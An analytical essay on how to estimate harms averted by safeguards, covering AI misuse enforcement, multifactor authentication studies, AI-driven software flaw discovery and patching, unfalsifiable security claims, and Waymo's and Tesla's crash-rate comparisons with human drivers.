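Enforcement by one AI company can also help another. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own service, which led Anthropic to find and remove an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. The posts had reached no real audience, so the ban probably prevented little harm.

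### Attempts nobody makes

Deterrence causes the opposite error. A safeguard that discourages people from trying leaves no blocks to count, so the log understates what it prevented.

In the earlier example with 1,000 attackers, suppose 600 hear that the company reports criminals to the police and never try. The other 400 make up to 100 attempts each, and 146 of them fail every time. The safeguards have then prevented 746 attacks instead of 366, but the number of blocks has fallen from 62,800 to 25,100. The 746 figure is right only if none of the 600 went to another service, and the company cannot tell from its logs whether any did.

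The Facebook study found that deleting comments deterred people whom the platform had already caught. Measuring the effect on people who never tried would require comparing attempts before and after a company announced a new safeguard, with a similar service that changed nothing as the control. Even then, some people who stayed away might have moved to the control service, which would make deterrence look stronger than it was.

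Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. Attackers may have stayed away because of the safeguards, or because the public could not use Mythos. They may have tried, been refused and moved to Anthropic's Opus models, which attackers did misuse in that period. Or they may have succeeded without Anthropic noticing. The safeguards prevented a great deal of harm in the first case and perhaps none in the last.

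## Methods from computer security for estimating averted attacks

Long before AI companies counted refused requests, businesses had to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks that might never come. A standard formula for this decision is the return on security investment:

return = (expected annual loss × share of loss avoided − annual cost) ÷ annual cost

The expected annual loss is what attacks would be expected to cost the business in a year without the security measure. Multiplying it by the share of that loss the measure avoids gives an estimate of the prevented harm in dollars.

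Suppose a business expects to lose $500,000 a year to break-ins, and a product that costs $100,000 a year would prevent 40% of that loss. The return on the product is 100%. The other rows halve or double both estimates.

| Expected annual loss | Share avoided | Loss avoided | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 20% | $50,000 | −50% |
| $500,000 | 40% | $200,000 | 100% |
| $1,000,000 | 80% | $800,000 | 700% |

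The business can read the cost off an invoice, and an error in it matters little. If the product costs 10% more than planned, the return falls from 100% to 82%. The other two inputs determine whether the purchase is worthwhile, but nobody observes either of them, because once the product is running, the business sees only the losses that still occur.

### Loss surveys and extreme answers

Much of the available information on losses from cybercrime comes from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a few answers can dominate the total. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, every dollar one of them reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission excluded two of about 5,000 responses to its 2006 survey of identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3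 billion to the estimate, more than tripling it.

Mistakes and lies mostly push the estimate up. A person who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. Invented answers matter more when real victims are rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported losses are false. Victims may also be more willing than other people to respond, which would inflate the count.

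Even honest survey answers give an unstable total, because a few victims bear most of the losses. In one set of complaints to a US crime centre, the average loss was $5,580 and the median $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that with losses this uneven, the top 1% of victims would account for 78% of the losses. A small survey's total will be too low if it misses those victims and far too high if it includes one. Florêncio and Herley advise ignoring any survey that does not publish the median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

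If the business in the example took its $500,000 from a survey that had tripled the true figure, its actual return would be −33%.

### Microsoft's study of multifactor authentication

Researchers can count break-ins instead of asking victims what they lost. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), who all worked at Microsoft, did this for the company's business accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* Multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. They used accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists had reviewed the logs of a sample and judged which accounts attackers had entered.

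To extend the count to all accounts, Meyer and colleagues borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to measure drug use and other things people underreport. They drew random samples of accounts to estimate what share of all break-ins the specialists had confirmed, then divided the number of confirmed break-ins by that share.

| | With multifactor authentication | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
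| Estimated break-ins in all accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts entered | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The prevented fraction is 99.22%. Meyer and colleagues also report that more than 99.99% of protected accounts stayed secure, but that figure alone is weak evidence of the protection's effect, since about 98.99% of unprotected accounts stayed secure too.

The result depends heavily on the step from confirmed to estimated break-ins. Each confirmed break-in represents about 39 estimated break-ins in the protected group and 466 in the unprotected group. If it represented the same number in both, the prevented fraction would be about 91%, which is still a large effect, but the remaining risk would be twelve times as high.

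A second test in the same study is more convincing because the researchers did not have to guess whether a blocked login was malicious or whether anybody would have acted. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 with multifactor authentication where attackers had tried to use the password. Multifactor authentication protected 98.6% of these accounts, which leaves about 113 break-ins. Most of the attackers would probably have got in with the password alone, though other defences might have caught some. The test does not show what they would have stolen, or how many moved on to an account without multifactor authentication.

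Meyer and colleagues write that codes sent by text message were 40.8% less effective than Microsoft's app. They are comparing failure rates, which were 1.66% for text messages and just under 1% for the app. Text-message codes therefore stopped 98.3% of attacks, while the app stopped 99.0%.

### Firms with one control tend to have others

In the comparison of all accounts, the 99.22% may also include the effects of other security measures. An employer that turns on multifactor authentication probably also updates its software, trains its staff and closes old accounts, and Meyer and colleagues report no adjustment for such differences.

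A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose multifactor authentication halves every firm's risk, but careful firms adopt it more often than careless ones.

| Firms | Number | Break-in rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with it | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Careless, with it | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Careful, without it | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Careless, without it | 800 | 10% | 80 |

The firms with multifactor authentication had 14 break-ins, and the same number of firms without it had 82. A researcher who could not tell careful firms from careless ones would report that multifactor authentication reduced break-ins by 83%, when the true reduction is 50%.

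Bias can also make security measures look less effective than they are. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed studies of cyber risk in 2021 and showed that simple comparisons can make security spending, or even installing updates, appear to go with more break-ins. This can happen because firms that attract more attackers, such as banks, also buy more protection. Woods and Böhme found that security measures explained differences between firms much better once studies accounted for how exposed each firm was and how many attackers it faced.

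Insurers are well placed to study this, because applicants list their controls on a form and the insurer later sees their claims. Their data also include the amount of money lost, which Microsoft's do not. But careful firms still have many controls at once. The problem of selective labels also arises again, because an insurer that refuses applicants without multifactor authentication never sees their claims. Applicants may also overstate their controls, and losses too small to claim don't appear in the data.

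### When a patched flaw is an averted attack

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers, but fixing a flaw does not necessarily avert an attack. Mosk (2026) argues in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, adds that the value of a report depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the software's own experts did.

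Older estimates suggest that two people seldom find the same flaw. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes the research organisation RAND as estimating that secretly held flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average, and that somebody else finds about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, about 16% would have a second finder within three years, though not every finder is an attacker. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives higher rediscovery rates of 12.7% for a set of more than 2,600 flaws and 21.9% for recent flaws in Android. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that RAND had asked a different question, which was how long a flaw stays secret.

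AI has probably made these rates too low. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could find flaws that an AI system had already found in real software. Most could be found again without the most advanced models, but no single run found them all. Repeating the scan helped, and dividing the runs among several models helped more. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so they had much less to search. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model with restricted access, and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three of the six for about $61 in total. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, found none.

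Easier rediscovery does not simply make every patch more valuable, because it helps defenders too. Suppose attackers would find a given flaw at a constant rate a per year, other defenders would find it at rate d, and the faulty code goes out of use at rate r. Then:

chance that attackers find it first = a ÷ (a + d + r)

With illustrative rates of 2%, 6% and 12%, the chance that attackers find the flaw first is 10%. If AI triples the speed of both attackers and defenders, the chance rises to about 17%. If only defenders get the AI, it drops to about 6%. A lab that fixes one flaw therefore averts an attack in at most that share of cases, since attackers who find a flaw may not use it.

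The patch must also work and reach users. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in this field, cites studies in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and patches for some business software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines. During that time, the announcement can help attackers by showing them where to look.

Patches can also crash systems. A lab that measures success by counting patches would count such a patch even if the crashes did more damage than the attacks it averted would have done.

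### Google's Big Sleep and an imminent attack

One case appears to meet the two hardest conditions. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, had discovered a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Google predicted attackers were about to use the flaw and "cut it off beforehand". If this account is right, attackers had already found the flaw and meant to use it.

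Google has published little evidence for this. A spokesperson told the news site The Record that the company's threat analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but couldn't identify the flaw, and that colleagues then used Big Sleep to isolate it. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* adds that Google would not name the attackers or describe the signs. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* found no reports of anyone exploiting SQLite flaws in real attacks. One would expect this whether Google stopped the attack in time or the attack was never close.

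How much credit Big Sleep deserves is also uncertain. It might not have looked in the right place without the analysts' tip, and Google's human experts might have found the flaw without it, either a week later or too late. Its last-added credit, meaning what it contributed beyond the analysts and experts, is the difference its speed made, but Google has not said how long the search took.

### Anthropic's candidates, reports and patches

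Claims about whole programmes are weaker, because they rarely include evidence about particular attackers. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The dashboard showed these totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
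| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside review. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one. About 12% of the reports led to patches. The share was much higher in an earlier project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which received 112 reports and fixed most of the issues in a single release.

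According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% of reviewed findings that turned out to be real include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Finding either kind does not avert an attack. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched if a fix arrived after the report, which does not prove that the report led to the fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes and treats 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Both points are partly mistaken. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, notes that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while maintainers have patched 629. Anthropic defines the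 ledger's duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they don't show whether other people found the flaws first.

VulnCheck's claim about quality is better supported. Maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Reading false reports leaves volunteers less time to fix other problems, and a net estimate of the scanner's benefit would subtract that lost time.

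VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. This is inconclusive because attackers may have had no use for the other 440, or the patches may have arrived in time. Mosk's data show that attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within three months. If the same share of the 629 patched flaws would otherwise have led to attacks, Anthropic's programme removed about six dangerous ones. That is a very rough guess, but removing even six could have prevented a lot of harm, since one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations.

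### Attacks on firms with early access

Mosk's study comes closer to an answer because it compares firms that had the AI with firms that could not get it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026 and compares 13 of these organisations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

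This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Lasting differences between firms, such as a better security team, cancel out. That removes much of the confounding in the multifactor comparison, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Mosk tested this assumption by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect.

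Firms with access to Mythos published about 120% more flaws than the comparison suggested they would have without it, or about 36 more per firm each month. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms over a shorter period, the increase was only about 40% and less certain. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams made up about a third of the increase. Outsiders, who did not have Mythos, also reported more flaws, so the model may not have caused the whole increase.

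Some of the flaws would have been found without the AI. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. The AI therefore seems to have taken over part of their work and freed them to look for flaws elsewhere. A figure that covered only the 13 firms would leave out the benefit to other firms.

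The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' published flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. This is possible because the firms published many more flaws. For example, 1.4% of 1,000 flaws is 14, and 0.5% of 2,200 is 11.

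Mosk concludes that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The fall in the share of flaws that were exploited supports this only weakly, since adding harmless flaws to the total would also lower it. If the patches had already averted many attacks, the number of exploited flaws should have dropped. It still may, because six months is a short time to see an effect when flaws stay secret for years. Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern across the industry. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from publication to attack had not noticeably changed.

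### Claims that no observation can refute

If attacks had risen at the firms with Mythos, a supporter could have said that they would have risen even more without it. Herley (*Unfalsifiability of security claims*, 2016) argues that much of computer security rests on claims of this kind. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow.

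Nobody can disprove a claim that some measure is necessary for security. A critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the advice to use a longer one. By contrast, one successful attack disproves a claim that a measure is *sufficient*.

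Herley worries that security advice can then only grow, because a new kind of attack is a reason to add a measure but no event is a reason to drop one. A person who followed the usual advice to keep a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree, so we should ask whether a measure makes a system safer. Herley's paper already considers the claim that a measure improves safety. The claim has support if people who use the measure suffer less harm than people who don't. If there is no difference, its defenders can still argue that the measure helps only in certain circumstances, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. They can also argue that attackers may have found an easier way in, or that the attack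 may be too rare to measure. For example, suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves the risk. In a year-long trial with ten million users in each group, we would expect ten victims without the measure and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes a more hopeful proposal, that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical proofs do. This works for claims that a defence is sufficient, since each successful attack shows where the defence fails, but not for claims that a defence is necessary, because no counterexample to those can turn up. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found that security researchers do not agree on what would make their field scientific.

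Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. Microsoft's data on accounts with leaked passwords meets this standard, because it would have disproved the claim for multifactor authentication if attackers with a stolen password had entered most of the protected accounts anyway. An AI lab that finds software flaws could make a similar prediction, for example that within two years attackers will exploit fewer unknown flaws in the software it has scanned than in comparable software it has not.

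## Comparing self-driving cars with human crash rates

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes probably the fullest account of harm prevented by any AI system. Prevented crashes are easier to estimate than prevented misuse because Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, federal rules require it to report crashes, and the millions of people who drive in the same cities provide a baseline crash rate.

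Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (55 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag opened (357 fewer) and 82% fewer that injured anyone (841 fewer). These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

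### Rebuilding the figure of 841

The calculation takes one line:

crashes prevented = (human crash rate − Waymo's crash rate) × miles Waymo drove

Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury is 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 such crashes at the benchmark rate, while Waymo had about 182, a difference of 841. Waymo also publishes rates for each city, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

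| City | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Waymo's rate | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 128 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the prevented crashes. Waymo's cars crash there about as often as they do elsewhere. The difference comes from the human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

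The total also grows as the cars drive more miles, even if they never improve, as long as they stay safer than the benchmark. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark through March, after about 220 million miles, and estimated that its cars were preventing about 13 more each week.

### Crashes that drivers never report

Waymo must report every crash in which somebody claims to have been hurt, but human drivers often don't call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for this. If police records contain the other 68%, the true number of injury crashes is about 1.47 times the recorded number (1 ÷ 0.68). Dividing Waymo's benchmark by 1.47 gives a recorded rate of about 2.56 crashes per million miles.

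| Human injury crashes assumed unreported | Expected crashes | Fewer crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 696 | 514 | 74% |
| 20% | 869 | 688 | 79% |
| 32% (Waymo's assumption) | 1,023 | 841 | 82% |
| 45% | 1,265 | 1,083 | 86% |

Dropping the correction removes 39% of the prevented crashes but lowers the percentage reduction by only eight points. The first row underestimates the benefit because it compares nearly complete records for Waymo with incomplete ones for human drivers. However, the 32% used in the correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location and that a confidence interval for the correction is hard to calculate.

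Airbag crashes provide a useful check. Waymo makes no correction for unreported ones, and still finds an 82% reduction.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for under-reporting by removing minor crashes from the self-driving cars' record instead. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Fourteen of the 64 were known to have injured someone, a rate per mile 81% lower than that of human drivers.

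The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best independent support for Waymo's percentages, though Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort similar descriptions by whether people would have called the police. The model classified 8.3% of the crashes that had caused an injury as ones where people would not have called, nearly always because the description left the injury out. Human readers who rely on such descriptions could miss some of Waymo's crashes for the same reason, although Teoh and colleagues also had the injury and airbag fields of each report.

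### Which streets and which crashes

The choice of streets matters even more than the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Dense neighbourhoods usually have more crashes per mile, so this weighting raises the human benchmark for a taxi service that spends much of its time downtown. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without this weighting.

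The two methods agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, and Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 and 1.73. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 4.56, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city during the study years.

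If Waymo had used their San Francisco rate, corrected for unreported crashes, it would have reported about 99 fewer injury crashes in San Francisco instead of 498, and about 440 fewer across all five cities instead of 841. Nearly half of the reported total therefore depends on Waymo's adjustment for location. That adjustment probably brings the estimate closer to the truth, because a driver in central San Francisco faces different risks from one in a suburb.

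The match is also imperfect in other ways. Waymo compares its cars with an average for human drivers in the same areas, not with drivers on "identical routes", as Quartz describes them. The mileage data are annual, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo understates its benefit.

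Waymo leaves freeways out of the benchmark because its cars have driven few miles on them. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo mostly operates.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's records count each Waymo that crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate instead would understate the human rate by more than 40%. However, the result can't be scaled up to a whole city, because if every car were a Waymo, each prevented collision between two cars would count twice.

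Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a cyclist, Waymo's rate would not include the crash. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but the exclusion would matter if driverless cars stop in unexpected places more often than people do.

### Three serious crashes

The largest percentage reduction, 94.8% for crashes with a serious injury or death, is based on the fewest crashes. That percentage and the difference of 55 crashes imply that Waymo had three, when human drivers would have had about 58. The city figures imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

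A count of three could easily have been one or seven by chance. The usual 95% interval for such a count runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the 58 expected crashes are treated as exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, or 49 to 57 serious crashes prevented.

That interval does not account for errors in the data. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%. On the other hand, Waymo does not correct the human benchmark for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes the benchmark too low.

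Results for single cities can be misleading. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance. Drivers no safer than average would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

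Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on setting insurance premiums, argues that each release creates a new risk and that results from one city may not apply to another with different streets. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Combining the versions is fine for estimating how many crashes the cars have prevented so far, but less suitable for predicting how many the next version will prevent in Boston, where the cars would have to drive in snow.

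### Insurance claims and crash types

Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which Jang reports as reductions of 88% and 92%. The injury estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two claims. If human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 71% to 99%.

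These were liability claims, made by people who held Waymo responsible for their losses. They tend to leave out crashes that were clearly someone else's fault, which may be why the reduction is larger than in Waymo's own count. The study is joint work, so it does not fully answer the critics Quartz mentions, who want more independent evaluations.

| Source | What it counts | Reduction | Fewer per million miles |
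|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% | 3.1 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes that people would probably report | 81% | 1.2 |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Liability claims for injury | 92% | 0.9 |

The three sources report similar percentage reductions but different amounts of prevented harm. Over 271.3 million miles, their rates would give 841 fewer crashes, about 330 fewer crashes and about 250 fewer claims. Some of the difference comes from the cities and years covered, but much of it comes from what each source counts. A broader definition of an injury crash adds crashes to both the human and the self-driving totals, so it can double or triple the number prevented while barely changing the percentage. The percentage prevented is therefore much better established than the figure of 841.

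Another check is to compare the types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang compared crashes of all companies' driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one. Human drivers were hit and hit others equally often.

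This fits Waymo's figures by crash type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, which make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, unless its own sudden braking contributes to the crash. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but could not rule it out from the data. The mix of crash types also can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, because it would stay the same if every type became twice as common.

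### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but a driverless taxi is often empty while driving to a passenger or a charging station. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. About 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers in the car.

Among the more serious crashes Jang studied, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44% when only cars with passengers were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. If injury crashes in Waymo's current data increased by the same ratio, having passengers in every car would raise them from 182 to about 283, and the number prevented would fall from 841 to about 740. This estimate is rough because cars carrying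 passengers may use different streets at different times.

Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes show a similar reduction, which is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

Whether to subtract the effect of empty cars depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. An empty car doesn't make the software a better driver, but it does keep one person out of a crash if a taxi driver would otherwise have been at the wheel.

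### Average drivers, attentive drivers and new cars

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the human drivers in its study also included such people. An average driver is the right baseline for estimating how Waymo changes the number of crashes on today's roads, if its cars replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is too easy a baseline for judging whether the software drives as well as a careful person could.

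For that second question, Waymo tests its software's collision avoidance against a model of a sober, attentive driver. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because, although police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have prevented about 330 injury crashes relative to them, not 841.

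New cars are an easier baseline to use because insurers know the age of the cars they cover. The Swiss Re study compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars, only slightly smaller reductions than against all cars. But a small change in a large percentage can mean a bigger change in the number of crashes prevented. The injury reductions against new cars and all cars imply that new cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. If they also had 20% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have prevented about 640 crashes relative to new cars.

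Newer cars have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo says emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it should prevent roughly an eighth of the total. The rest of the difference could come from other equipment, or from the kind of people who buy new cars.

Taxi and ride-hail drivers would be a closer match for Waymo's business. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data from Uber trips and other human ride-hailing as baselines in San Francisco. At that point, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to California. Waymo says no public source gives crashes and mileage for such drivers across the range of outcomes it studies.

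### What the ride replaced

Every figure so far assumes that a person would have driven each mile that Waymo drove. A more general formula separates the miles Waymo drove from the human driving it replaced:

crashes prevented = human crash rate × human-driven miles replaced − Waymo's crash rate × miles Waymo drove

Waymo's figure of 841 applies if its cars replace as many miles of human driving as they drive themselves. The two distances may be close when a passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber, since Uber drivers also travel without passengers between trips. If the passenger would have driven their own car, the miles Waymo drives empty are extra traffic. A Waymo trip replaces no driving if the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, which would run anyway, or would not have made the trip.

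In a hypothetical example, Waymo gives 100 five-mile rides and drives three miles without passengers for each ride, for a total of 800 miles.

| Rides | What each ride replaced | Human-driven miles replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A ride-hail car with the same empty miles | 320 |
| 30 | The passenger's own car | 150 |
| 20 | A bus | 0 |
| 10 | No trip | 0 |
| Total | | 470 |

Waymo's 800 miles would have replaced 470 miles of human driving, or about 59% as many. Applying that share to Waymo's real mileage and crash rates would give about 420 fewer injury crashes, half the published number.

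Waymo's cars would reduce injury crashes overall only if more than 18% of their miles replaced human driving, because their crash rate (0.67) is 18% of the human rate (3.77). Below that share, they would add crashes. Waymo replies that crashes would rise only if it increased the total distance everyone drives by more than 80%, which it calls unrealistic. That threshold is far too high, because crashes would rise once more than about 82% of *Waymo's own* miles were additional. If all its miles were additional, its cars would have added about 182 injury crashes while hardly changing total traffic. In the IIHS study, Waymo drove 50 million miles and human drivers drove 222 billion.

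It is unlikely that so many of Waymo's miles are additional. Waymo says its service is comparable to human ride-hailing, and cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving. The most direct way to find out would be to survey passengers about what they would otherwise have done, but Waymo's safety page does not include such a survey. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit, and suggest studying how many miles ride-hail cars and robotaxis each drive.

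The harm prevented also depends on which driver a ride replaces. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk had a much higher crash risk than the average driver, so that ride prevents more expected harm than the benchmark implies. A service used mainly by people leaving bars could prevent more than 841 crashes over the same distance, even if some of its miles would not otherwise have been driven.

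### Tesla's highway miles

Tesla's quarterly safety reports, which began in 2018, show how a less careful comparison can go wrong. They compared the distance between crashes when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was switched on with the average for all American vehicles. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, and Tesla's cars were newer than average. Tesla also counted only crashes that triggered an airbag or another restraint, while the national average included milder crashes reported to the police.

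A difference in the mix of roads driven can by itself create a large false benefit. If people crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and do 30% of their driving on highways, they average 2.4 crashes per million miles. Software that was as safe as people on each kind of road, but did 90% of its driving on highways, would average 1.2. Its maker could report 50% fewer crashes per mile even though the software had prevented none.

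In late 2025 Tesla began publishing a separate figure for roads other than highways, which removes part of this problem. But a person still has to supervise the software in Tesla owners' cars and take over when it makes a mistake, so the comparison measures the driver and the software together. To find how much harm the software prevents beyond what the driver and car would prevent without it, Tesla would have to compare similar drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the software on and off.

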